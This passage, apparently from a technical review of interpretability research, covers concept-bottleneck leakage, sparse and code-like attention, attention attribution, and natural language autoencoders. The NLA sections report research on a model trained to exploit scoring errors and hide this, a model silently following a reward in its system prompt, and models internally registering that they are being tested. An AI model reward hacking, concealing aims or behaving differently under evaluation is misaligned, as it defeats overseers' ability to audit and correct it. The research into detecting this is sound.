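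To test this, they withheld some attributes from the concept list and trained classifiers to predict them, first from the true concepts alone and then from those concepts plus the model's internal scores. Leakage is the share of uncertainty about a withheld attribute that the internal scores remove. The table gives results for MPI3D, an image dataset where the task is to name an object's shape, and for the bird photographs with fewer than half of the attribute groups used as concepts.

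| Model | Shapes: leakage | Shapes: accuracy | Birds: leakage | Birds: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No concepts | 35.0% | 100.0% | 3.8% | 77.4% |
| Standard bottleneck | 28.1% | 99.9% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| Concept embeddings | 43.2% | 100.0% | 3.9% | 77.5% |
| Binary concepts, predicted in sequence | 28.2% | 24.2% | 3.9% | 75.5% |
| Bottleneck with strong leakage penalty | 0.0% | 24.9% | 2.4% | 73.5% |

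The results for shapes strongly support the argument. The standard bottleneck identifies the shape almost perfectly, though its concepts allow only 24% accuracy once rounded to 0 or 1, so nearly all its success must come from information that the concepts' names don't cover. The binary model's leakage stays high because the classifiers use its scores before rounding, but its last layer can't use that extra information. On birds, leakage is low in every model, including the one without concepts, and most of the differences are within the margin of error.

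The penalty in the last row pulls each unit towards a fixed value that depends only on its concept, such as +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The model also adds random noise to each unit, which masks small differences like those that separated gulls from terns. In this design, a correction sets the unit to its fixed value. Almudévar and colleagues found that standard bottlenecks sometimes made more errors as people corrected more concepts, and that models with a mild or medium penalty benefited most from corrections.

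The penalty works less well on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, where the strongest version reduced leakage only from 18.5% to 17.6%. Almudévar and colleagues say that the loss of accuracy shouldn't count against their method, because it means the model relies less on unnamed information. That makes sense if the concepts have to explain the prediction. But for a developer who has to deploy the model, a drop in accuracy from 99.9% to 24.9% means the list of concepts is unusable.

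### The case for leakage

Experts can rarely list every concept a task needs, so a model that uses only the listed concepts will often be inaccurate. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), who helped develop concept embeddings, argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that models with incomplete concept lists need leakage, and that researchers should control it instead of trying to eliminate it.

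On this account, leakage is benign if the leaked part contains whatever the input reveals about the answer beyond the concepts, and if each concept's own contribution stays in the part that a correction changes. To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training term that measures the error in the answer when every concept has its true value.

He tested the idea on birds with only 22 of the 112 concepts. A model with 500 unlabelled units in its side channel was 73.3% accurate, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained bottleneck without a side channel. The two predicted the concepts about equally well, and the model with the side channel also did better overall when people corrected concepts. For each species, he compared the five largest weights in the two models' last layers. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, about as many as two training runs of the model without a side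 channel shared. Without the extra training term, only 2.0 matched.

This is good evidence that a leaky model can use its concepts sensibly, but it doesn't show that the concepts explain its answers. Hundreds of small weights on unlabelled units can add up to more than five large ones. The leaky model must also have been right on at least 25.7% of the test images where the strict one was wrong. After several corrections, it outperformed the strict model with all its concepts corrected, so some of its accuracy must come from information outside the 22 concepts.

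Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that complaints about leakage making models uninterpretable are often unfalsifiable, because the critics don't define interpretability. This is fair to papers that only make that complaint, but less fair to Almudévar and colleagues' measure of leakage or Debot and Marra's agreement score, since either could have shown that a model doesn't have the problem. Applying the agreement score to the leaky bird model would show how often its answers depend on the 500 unlabelled units.

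The defence is strongest on practical grounds, because when concepts are missing, a strict model can't fully explain the task either, and it is less accurate. But its low accuracy is a sign that the concepts are insufficient, whereas with a leaky model people would have to measure the leak to find this out. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leaked information can include shortcuts, such as recognising a bird by its background, but treats this as a general problem with neural networks. Even if it is, the shortcuts are a problem for safety monitoring, because people who look only at the named concepts would not see them.

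### Corrections that make things worse

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) show in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* that the two conditions for benign leakage don't guarantee that corrections help. They prove that even when one condition holds exactly and the other almost exactly, correcting the concepts can increase the average error by any amount. The last layer learns from particular combinations of predicted concepts and side-channel values. A correction changes the concept but leaves the side channel unchanged, which can create a combination that didn't occur in training.

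Correcting only some concepts can make a prediction less accurate, even without leakage. Suppose a model adds two signs of disease, each with a true value of 2, but estimates them as 3 and 1. The errors cancel, so the total of 4 is correct. If a doctor corrects only the first sign, the total falls to 3, and it returns to 4 only when the second is corrected too. People are unlikely to check hundreds of concepts, so most real corrections will be partial.

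Verghese and colleagues measured this on the bird photographs. They drew up 80 lists of 50 concepts and trained three models with side channels on each list. They then corrected the concepts one at a time, in 512 random orders. They counted an order as harmful if, at any point along it, the average loss was higher than with no corrections.

Correcting all 50 concepts increased the loss in the model trained without Espinosa Zarlenga's term and slightly reduced it in the model trained with the term. Even with the term, 91.2% of correction sequences were still harmful at some point. Verghese and colleagues added a second term that penalises any single correction that raises the loss, and the share fell to 51.4%. Accuracy was about 78% in all three versions.

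The 91.2% figure overstates the harm, because a path counts as harmful however small the increase in loss. The largest increase along a path averaged 0.0054 without the second term and 0.0004 with it. For comparison, correcting everything in a model with neither term raised the loss by 0.0198. In practice, corrections could do better than in this test because experts would choose what to correct, or worse because experts would sometimes be wrong.

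### Bottlenecks fitted to a finished model

In a model trained with a bottleneck, the concept scores help produce the answer even if they leak. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a unit labelled "sports" that also contains information about gender. The unit's weights correctly predict what happens when someone changes it, and only its name is incomplete.

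Researchers can also fit a bottleneck to a trained model by reading concepts from its activations and predicting its answers from them. Developers can run the result as a new model in place of the original, or use it as a surrogate to explain the original, in which case leakage becomes a fidelity problem.

Suppose the original network recognises ducks by the water behind them. A surrogate has a concept for webbed feet, and its score for that concept is slightly higher when the activations contain signs of water. The surrogate could match every answer the original gives, and its readers would conclude that the original relies on feet. Rounding the scores would remove the information about water and lower the surrogate's behavioural fidelity, but the resulting disagreements would show that the concepts don't account for the original's answers.

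The original network may not represent the chosen concepts clearly. Koh and colleagues trained linear probes to read the bird attributes from a network trained without attribute labels. The probes were wrong about 9% of the time, compared with 3% for a bottleneck model's concept scores.

A bottleneck can also make a network seem more reliable than it is. Koh and colleagues pasted photos of each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then reassigned the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network's test error was 62.7%, compared with 48.2% for both the joint and independent bottlenecks. These bottlenecks were trained on the labels, not as surrogates for the ordinary network, but anyone who used one to explain that network would underestimate how much it relied on backgrounds.

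Some fitted designs include a side channel. In one that Debot and Marra describe, a simple model calculates a score from the concepts and an unreadable model adds a correction. Like the error terms in an attribution graph, this correction improves the match with the original model, but the concepts explain no more than before.

### Language models with named concepts

A complete list of concepts is harder to write for language than for birds. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, says that strict bottlenecks often lose accuracy because they discard information the chosen concepts don't cover. It adds that a single number can't express much about a word with several meanings, which is one reason to use concept embeddings. Another method, Codebook Features, needs no labels because it restricts activations to a learned vocabulary of codes, and people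 work out afterwards what the codes mean.

Madsen and colleagues at the company Guide Labs built Steerling-8B, one of the largest models trained with named concepts. It has 8 billion parameters and 33,732 named concepts, most of them topics. Language models proposed and named the concepts, and a smaller model then labelled about 11 billion passages, too many to label by hand. The labels show which concepts occur in a passage, but not at which words.

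The concept module sits between the last transformer layer and the output. It splits the final state h into three parts:

h = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

The named part is a sum of learned directions, each multiplied by its concept's score. The unnamed part has the same form but uses a much larger set of unlabeled directions. Since the output layer is linear, each part makes an exact, separate contribution to the score of every possible next token.

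The remainder is whatever the other two parts leave out, which guarantees exactness, as with error terms. When the model keeps the remainder, the module blocks no information. The important quantity is therefore how much of each prediction comes from the named concepts. Training encourages the model to use them by randomly dropping the remainder, sometimes replacing the predicted concepts with the labelled ones to discourage leakage, and penalising correlation between the named and unnamed parts. The penalty detects only linear relationships, so the unnamed part could still contain information about named concepts in another form.

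Madsen and colleagues report that predictions rely less on the remainder as models grow. But their measure counts named and unnamed concepts together, so it could improve even if the named concepts contributed less.

The measured drop in performance is small. Steerling-8B learned from 1.35 trillion tokens, and its average benchmark score is within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. This comparison can't isolate the effect of the concepts, because Steerling-8B had less training and generates text differently, by filling in masked tokens. To isolate it better, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without the concept module across a thousandfold range of compute. They found a small, fixed shift in the exponents that describe how the best model size and the loss change with compute, and concluded that the drop in performance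 doesn't grow with scale.

That conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a fixed difference between the exponents means that the relative gap in loss changes with compute. In an invented example where loss falls as C^(−0.050) without concepts and C^(−0.049) with them, the ratio of the second loss to the first grows by about 0.7% with every thousandfold increase in compute C. Such a small change might never matter in practice. The module takes up about 4% of the model's parameters, and its share would be smaller in a larger model with the same concepts.

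Madsen and colleagues also checked whether the concepts make sense to people. Annotators who saw the words most strongly associated with a concept in the training text found a recognisable concept in 55% of their judgements and incoherent words in 17%. For 34 concepts, other annotators rated how well various names fitted the words, without knowing where the names came from. Automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by people averaged 3.50. These results support using the names to describe groups of passages, but they don't show whether the model's units contain only what their names suggest.

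The module also describes only the final state. All the transformer layers before it are unconstrained, and Madsen and colleagues don't claim that the whole model is understandable. Someone could learn that a "medicine" concept raised a word's score without learning how the earlier layers computed that medicine was relevant.

People can steer Steerling-8B by adding or subtracting a concept's direction, but this can have side effects. Subtracting the direction for academic and commercial publishing also makes unrelated words such as "breakpoints" more likely, because the direction lowers their scores. To avoid this, Madsen and colleagues reduce only the scores of words that the direction raises.

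## Restricting attention

In the transformer layers that Steerling-8B leaves unconstrained, only attention moves information between positions in the text, so restricting attention should make that movement easier to follow.

### Where a head reads and what it moves

An attention layer contains several heads that run in parallel. To determine where to read, a head turns the vector at the current position i into a query q_i, and the vector at each position j up to and including i into a key k_j. It scores each pair and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

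score(i, j) = q_i · k_j / √d

weight(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / Σₘ exp(score(i, m))

Here d is the number of entries in the query. The head then moves content by multiplying the vector at each position by a fixed matrix M and adding up the results according to the weights:

output(i) = Σⱼ weight(i, j) × M x_j

The weights alone can therefore be misleading. A head may put 90% of its weight on one word and still have little effect, because M shrinks that word's vector to almost nothing or later layers don't use the result. After the first layer, the vector at a word's position also contains information from other words. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) cites a 2019 paper by Jain and Wallace as evidence that analysing attention patterns can mislead. Sparse weights give a shorter list of positions but solve neither problem. More recent studies therefore change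 what the heads read or write and measure the effect on the model's output.

Attention is even harder to interpret when many heads share a task. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-2 a string of letters followed by most of a second copy. They ranked the heads by how much each affected the prediction of the next letter, then froze all but the highest-ranked. They had to keep 61 heads to preserve 90% of the model's preference for the right letter. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that attention has its own form of superposition, with one behaviour spread over several heads. If so, studying one head at a time could be misleading.

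### Removing connections from a finished model

Developers often limit attention to save computation, for example by letting each token attend only to a window of recent tokens. Such fixed patterns don't reflect what a model has learned. *Data-Informed Global Sparseness in Attention Mechanisms for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) instead averaged a model's attention over its training data, removed the connections that were weak on average, and retrained the model without them. Performance was comparable, which suggests that many connections are unnecessary.

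Draye and colleagues let the connections vary with the input. They add a gate to each connection, which opens with a probability that depends on q_i · k_j. A closed gate sets the weight to zero. Because the remaining weights aren't rescaled, a head can also read nothing at all. Further training then minimises

expected number of open gates, subject to loss ≤ τ

where τ is a target close to the original model's loss. The training procedure increases the pressure to close gates when the loss is below the target and relaxes it when the loss is above.

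| Model | Parameters | Connections kept | Original loss (nats) | Target loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 0.22% | 3.48 | 3.50 |
| OLMo-7B | 7 billion | 0.44% | 2.25 | 2.29 |

The restriction leaves fewer than ten connections per head in a 64-token text, the length used for GPT-2. Both models finished within 0.01 nats of their targets, and the increases in loss raise perplexity by about 2% and 4%. These increases are measured against the original models, not copies given the same extra training, so the restriction's effect could be somewhat larger.

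In a preliminary experiment, Draye and colleagues trained a dense and a sparse version of Llama 3.2 1B on the same 5 billion tokens, with texts of up to 8,192 tokens. The sparse version kept about 0.4% of its connections and scored 91.9% and 92.2% on two tests of finding information in long texts, compared with 91.8% and 92.5% for the dense version.

The sparse models had smaller circuits. In the letter-copying task, the sparse GPT-2 needed 9 heads instead of 61. On other tasks, such as working out which of two people receives an object, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections. The reduction in heads is more informative because training had already removed nearly all the connections before the search for circuits began.

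These circuits describe the sparse GPT-2, a new model that has almost the same loss as the dense original but clearly moves information differently. Draye and colleagues compared the most important heads in the two models on two tasks and found an overlap of 40% to 50%. For individual connections, the overlap was only 5% to 10%, compared with 2% to 5% for randomly matched heads. The original also directs much of its attention in later layers to the marker that begins the text, but in the sparse version this falls to about zero from the sixth layer onward.

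Draye and colleagues accept this because they want to reorganise the computation rather than preserve it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists the need to fine-tune a trained model as the method's main limitation. For an auditor, the more serious problem is that fine-tuning changes the mechanism they want to explain. A developer could avoid this problem by deploying the sparse model itself, which is more realistic here than with sparse weights because the increase in loss is small.

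### Attention as readable code

A stricter approach is to allow only operations that translate into code. Friedman and colleagues did this in 2023 with Transformer Programs, in which the residual stream is a set of named variables and each block writes to a new one. A standard head reads from exactly one position, using a rule that matches each query value to one key value. Other heads count matches, and the MLPs are lookup tables.

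In one small task, the model receives a sequence of letters and numbers such as "a1b2b2a" and has to give the number that followed the final letter at its earlier appearance, here 1. The first attention head copies the previous token into each position. The second finds a number whose preceding letter matches the current one. Researchers call this pattern an induction head, and it appears directly in the Python code extracted from the model.

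During training, a head can blend several choices, and a temperature setting gradually forces it towards one. The extracted program behaves identically to the final model, in which every choice is discrete, but it may not match the blended model that training started from.

Friedman and colleagues reported that their programs exceeded 99% accuracy on five of seven small algorithmic tasks. Ordinary transformers did better on most tasks, and the gap grew with longer inputs and larger vocabularies, to over 50 percentage points in the hardest setting. Friedman and colleagues attribute the gap more to training than to the restrictions, because for many of the tasks someone could write a perfect program of this form by hand. On recognising names in news text, the program scored 76.1 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, compared with 70.5 for an ordinary transformer. But the ordinary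 transformer was a weak baseline, only 4.3 points above the 66.2 scored by giving each word its most common label.

Per-token accuracy also overstates how well the programs perform. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, retrained them and counted an answer as correct only if every token was right.

| Task | Tokens correct | Whole answers correct |
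|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Counting values with equal frequency | 98.41% | 97.45% |
| Addition with position hints | 91.52% | 39.66% |
| Ranking values by frequency | 82.89% | 16.45% |
| Addition | 75.12% | 2.73% |

Better training examples and other changes, including more heads, raised accuracy on addition to 76.30%. Lee and colleagues also measured how much accuracy can be lost in the move to discrete choices. At one point in training, a blended model got 90.50% of additions entirely right, but the program extracted from it got only 14.16%. The program behaves very differently from the blended model, so it is an unreliable guide to that model.

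Readable code helped Lee and colleagues find and fix a fault in a program meant to count how often each value occurs. The program was perfect on its test set but answered six when given seven copies of 4. They could see from the code that it counted seven correctly but had no label for seven, because none of its training examples needed one. They added examples with larger counts and retrained five models, and all five were right on every one of the 335,922 permitted inputs.

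Lee and colleagues had less success with the programs that rank values by frequency, each over 2,000 lines of Python. Given the list 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the correct ranking is 4, 3, 1, but one program returned 4, 4, 1. They traced the error to a correct count of the 4s, which lowered the score for 3 by 8.6 and the score for 4 by only 1.4. They could explain individual mistakes like this one but could not recover the whole algorithm.

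Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, limit each variable to a single number and train each attention head to copy a value from one position. Small MLPs, usually with two inputs, do the arithmetic, and a search program finds formulas that match them. The extracted programs were fully accurate on 20 of 24 integer tasks. Of the other four, one scored 67% and another 2%. Zhang and colleagues compared their method with one based on recurrent networks, so their results don't show how much accuracy an ordinary transformer would lose under these restrictions. They acknowledge that the restrictions reduce expressive power, since combining information from many positions may take more layers as the text gets longer.

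One of their experiments shows how easily the mechanism can change while the answers stay the same. A model trained to output the larger of the last two numbers usually calculated it with the formula

max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y)

When Zhang and colleagues removed the model's MLPs and retrained it, the model solved the task with a head that attends to the larger number and copies it.

Bilinear attention keeps the freedom to read from many positions but removes the softmax. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues multiply two sets of scores together and use the product as the weight:

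weight(i, j) = (q_i · k_j) × (q′_i · k′_j)

The whole attention layer is then a polynomial of degree 5 in its inputs, so tensor similarity applies to it. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues cite earlier work as showing that these transformers perform comparably to standard ones. The layer is easier to analyse with algebra but not necessarily easier to understand by inspection, because the attention weights can be negative and no longer add up to 1.

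All these designs require training a new model. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, instead take ordinary small transformers that are already trained and rewrite each one as a program in a version of RASP, a language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. The rewriting is exact if the normalisation steps can be made linear, but the program has a separate variable for every path through the layers. For a four-layer model that finds the most frequent character in a string, the program was 16,201,616 lines long. Pruning reduced it to three lines, which count the characters and favour the most common.

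Huang and colleagues call a program faithful if it matches the model's prediction at every scored position on at least 90% of inputs. They found faithful programs for all eight algorithmic tasks and 9 of the 14 formal languages on which the model generalised to texts longer than those in training. They found none for models that didn't generalise this way. A faithful program describes the original model, but can still differ from it on up to one input in ten. The method seems to work only on models that have already learned something simple, and they think it unlikely that a whole language model could be written as a short program.

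### Freezing the pattern

Attribution graphs freeze the original model's attention weights, so they can show how content moves between positions but not why a head attended to the positions it did.

Ameisen and colleagues found that this made the graph essentially useless for many prompts. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku read a text that mentions Aunt Sally and ends with a second "Aunt", and it predicted "Sally". The graph showed information moving from the first "Sally" to the prediction, but not that the model chose that word because it had followed "Aunt". When the model answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the question but didn't show how the model had picked the right option.

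One could also replace attention with a sparse surrogate, as transcoders replace MLPs. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) used such a surrogate alongside transcoders in a two-layer model and recovered an induction circuit. The model was too small to show much else. Like a transcoder, the surrogate could also match the layer's output while computing it differently.

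### Explaining the pattern with pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, partly fill the gap by explaining the original model's attention scores. They use SAEs to write the vector at each position as a sum of features. If the query position has features f₁, f₂ and so on with strengths a₁, a₂ and so on, and the key position has features g₁, g₂ and so on with strengths b₁, b₂ and so on, the score is

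Σₘ Σₙ aₘ bₙ (fₘᵀ W gₙ) + terms for biases and SAE errors

where W combines the head's query and key matrices. Each term is a query-key attribution, the amount that one pair of features adds to the score. The terms add up exactly, but there are a lot of them. With 100 active features at each position, one score has 10,000 feature pairs.

Researchers also need to know which attention heads carried the information along an edge of the graph. When two transcoder features are several layers apart, the number of possible routes between them through the heads grows exponentially with the number of layers. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by fitting an SAE at every layer, so that each edge passes through at most one layer of attention. But steps through the MLPs are then no longer linear, and an explanation may hold only for the prompt it came from.

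In the Aunt Sally example, the relevant heads responded to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Kamath and colleagues tested this by changing the aunt-or-uncle features at "Sally" only where these heads compute their keys. When they suppressed these features, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested common aunts' names instead. They had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads, but on fewer than half as many when they froze the attention of all the other heads, probably because later heads otherwise compensate. Freezing attention can therefore hide backup mechanisms as well as the reasons for a pattern.

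For the multiple-choice question, the key features marked which answer was correct, and moving them to another option changed the model's choice. Kamath and colleagues could not fully explain how the model identified the correct answer, because error nodes hid the earlier steps.

The researchers asked Haiku whether a banana is yellow. Some attention heads attend to "banana" when the stated colour fits, and others when it doesn't. Replacing "yellow" features with "red" ones in these heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The researchers had expected Haiku to work out the banana's colour and then compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

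These interventions are good evidence about the original model, though only for a few prompts. The attributions also explain only the scores, not the final weights, which depend on the scores of other positions too. If two positions score 2 and 0, the first gets 88% of the weight. Adding a third position with a score of 4 cuts that to 12% without changing any of the first position's attributions. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the scores of competing positions but have no automatic way to find which positions matter.

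Other methods look for small sets of directions instead of individual feature pairs. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) identifies low-dimensional features that make heads attend to particular tokens. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* splits the space that queries and keys share into a few readable parts, some of which represent categories of meaning.

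Sparse attention makes this kind of analysis much easier, because a closed connection contributes zero. Draye and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on both versions of GPT-2 and compared ten attribution graphs. The sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90% of an average edge. The computation took minutes instead of hours. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model carried most of the influence from "large" to "small", compared with more than 40 in the original. The shorter explanation applies only to the retrained model, and the original may still depend on the other heads.

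## Describing internal states in plain English

Most methods for explaining activations, including query-key attributions, produce a list of features that people still have to interpret. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) instead writes the whole explanation in English. In one respect this is the strictest legibility constraint, because the activation must be reconstructed from words alone. But the networks that write and read those words are large language models, which are no easier to understand than the model they describe.

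### From an activation to words and back

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) starts with two copies of the model being explained. One copy, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a short description. The other, the reconstructor, turns the description back into an activation.

The original model is run on some text, and its activation h at one token is recorded and rescaled to length 1. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt with an instruction to describe a vector, and h (multiplied by a constant) replaces one token's usual vector in that prompt. The verbalizer is not given the original text. It writes a description in four or five short passages, which the reconstructor takes as input. The reconstructor has only the layers up to the one h came from, and a learned linear map turns its last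 activation into ĥ, an estimate of h. The error is ‖h − ĥ‖².

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with descriptions as inputs and activations as targets. The verbalizer can't learn this way because it picks whole words, and gradients can't pass through that choice from the error back to its weights. It is trained by reinforcement learning instead, with −‖h − ĥ‖² as its reward. In the open models, it writes several descriptions of each activation, and training favours those with above-average rewards. If four descriptions give errors of 0.30, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.55, the average is 0.40, so training makes the first two more likely and the last less likely.

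For three Claude models, the finished NLAs explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations, an FVU of 0.2 to 0.4. Each NLA reads only one layer, usually about two thirds of the way through the model, and the choice of layer affects what its descriptions include. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit errors in the system that scores its answers, and to hide this. Descriptions from NLAs that read a layer just before the midpoint mentioned these errors, and AI auditors using one of these NLAs could identify the hidden aim without seeing the training data. Descriptions from NLAs that read a later layer mentioned some of the model's odd habits but not what connected them.

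NLAs also take a lot of compute to run. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so writing one for every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### Keeping the text readable

The reconstruction error does not measure whether the descriptions are in English, so the verbalizer could write any string of tokens that the reconstructor had learned to decode. In some early runs, the text became garbled even as reconstruction improved.

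Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and writes what a language model would probably be attending to at the end of each. Both copies then train on these summaries, paired with the matching activations. This alone explains 30% to 40% of the variance. During reinforcement learning, a KL penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting away from that style. In simplified form,

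reward = −‖h − ĥ‖² − β × KL(verbalizer now, verbalizer after the warm start)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. A private code now has to improve reconstruction enough to outweigh the penalty. The disadvantage is that the descriptions begin as imitations of Claude's guesses about another model, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

The two measures seem to have prevented a private code so far. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, found a similar result for an open NLA. When another model reworded a description, the reconstruction typically moved only 2.1% of the way towards the reconstruction of an unrelated conversation.

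Copying is harder to rule out, because a verbalizer can also score well by repeating the text the model has just read. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained an NLA that reads 12 consecutive positions in Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The longest passages it copied averaged 11.2 tokens, compared with 2.8 for a standard NLA. A reconstructor trained on only the last 12 tokens of the text, instead of a description, explained 64% of the variance, compared with about 80% for the NLA. Much of a good score could therefore come from text that an auditor can already read.

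However, the descriptions do contain more than the text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied verbalizers to models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. At some points in a transcript the descriptions named the word, which a verbalizer that only copied the text would not do. In a similar test, *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) described the difference between each fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's, and recovered the secret word for most of the models.

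### Steering a model by editing its description

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, about someone who sees a carrot and has to "grab it". At the end of that line, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had already planned its rhyme. To test this, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, along with related words such as "carrots" to "cheese". They reconstructed an activation from each version and called the difference Δ. They then changed the original activation to

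h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength of the change. When α was large enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines made little sense.

They also tried replacing the whole activation with the one reconstructed from the edited description. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently made Haiku 3.5 produce "mouse", with an NLA that read the layer where earlier work had located the planning. The descriptions therefore seem to include enough of the plan to redirect Haiku 3.5 but not Opus 4.6.

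In another experiment, the system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions of one token and steered the model with the difference. This produced odd numbers more often than steering with a random vector did. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and they could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

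The descriptions also helped researchers find a fault in training data. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions of its internal states referred to that language well before the answer began, as if the model had classified the user as a non-native English speaker. The researchers suspected that someone had translated training prompts into English but left the answers in the original language, and later found such data.

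It is less clear that anyone needed an NLA to think of this explanation. Karvonen and colleagues gave two older Claude models only a description of the behaviour and asked for five possible causes. Opus 4.1 listed the right cause among its first three in all 10 attempts, and Opus 4.5 did so in 6 of 10.

### Identifying a state without explaining it

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld argue that a good reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to identify an activation, but not that it correctly explains what the activation does. Suppose a description says that an activation responds to words like "sorry", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the part about "sorry". If someone replaced the second part with a claim that the model was estimating the reader's social class, the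 score would change only as far as the new words moved the reconstruction, so a false explanation that left the reconstruction unchanged would score as well as a true one.

An experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues partly supports this. They deleted individual claims from descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting true claims worsened it more than deleting false ones, but deleting false claims related to the text worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld conclude that reconstruction depends on how close the claims are to the text, and that truth helps only because true claims tend to be closer. The experiment covered only claims about the input text, so it can't show how claims about the model's reasoning affect reconstruction.

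The steering tests measure the model's behaviour, so they add evidence that reconstruction can't provide. They support the claim that changing certain words in a description produces a direction that affects the model's output. In the poem test, that direction might make words like "mouse" more likely whatever the model had planned. The reward test is stronger in this respect, because the edit doesn't supply the answer.

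Fraser-Taliente and colleagues infer that the description captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld point out that the model may have reacted to the edit as it would to a prompt saying that even numbers are penalised. This narrower interpretation fits the evidence better, because a direction for "penalty" might steer the model away from even numbers even if the verbalizer had invented the original mention of a reward. The test shows that the altered state influences the choice, but not whether the original state is a belief, a copy of the instructions or something else. It also provides no evidence for the unedited parts of the description.

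Similar doubts apply to using NLAs to detect whether a model suspects it is being tested. On 7 of 16 evaluations, descriptions mentioned a test in more than 5% of transcripts, although the model never said it suspected one. These mentions became more frequent when researchers steered the model towards awareness of being tested, and generally less frequent when they made the prompts more realistic. Some internal state evidently tracks these changes, but as Šekrst and Geld argue, a state that represents artificial prompts or benchmark formatting could behave the same way.

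One suggestion is to mark every claim about what a state does as a hypothesis until it passes an independent test. If editing the claim doesn't change the reconstruction, the reconstruction score doesn't support the claim. If the reconstruction does change, researchers can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and check whether the model behaves as the claim predicts.

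### How often the descriptions are wrong

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that NLAs often invent details. For a text about Korean royal records, an NLA named a historical source that the text did not mention. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers therefore look for recurring themes and confirm important findings by other means, such as attribution graphs, steering or searches of the training data. Šekrst and Geld object that such confirmation is hardest to get for hidden aims and deception, where it matters most.

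Denamganaï tested directly whether an NLA can tell a true description from a false one, using conversations with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The NLA's own reconstructor rebuilt the activation from each description, and a description scored better if its reconstruction was closer to the real activation. The right description scored better in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other conversations, but in only 60.2% of comparisons with versions containing one false claim, where guessing would give 50%. The 95% confidence interval for the 60.2% figure, based on 35 conversations, is 47% to 73%.

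In one case, the only change in the false version was from "trademark" to "copyright". The table shows how much each kind of change increased the angle between the reconstruction and the true activation, on average.

| Change to the description | Increase in error |
|---|---|
| One word swapped mechanically | 0.05° |
| One claim made false | 0.06° |
| Light rewording, same meaning | 1.78° |
| Description of another conversation | 23.86° |

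Rewording a description without changing its meaning therefore did far more damage than making one of its claims false. This strongly supports the distinction between identifying an activation and describing it truthfully, although the test covers only one NLA. Denamganaï also assumes that the original descriptions were true. When the original detail was already false, both versions were false, which would pull the result towards 50%. All the false claims concerned the conversation, so the result doesn't show how well NLAs describe plans or intentions.

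Training can reduce false claims. Bazzani and Mossing added a short final phase in which an AI judge rewarded true claims and penalised false ones, and the descriptions became substantially more accurate. When they used the judge throughout training, the descriptions became vague. The judge ignored claims about the model's inner state because it could not check them, so this training does not directly correct the claims that matter most for safety.

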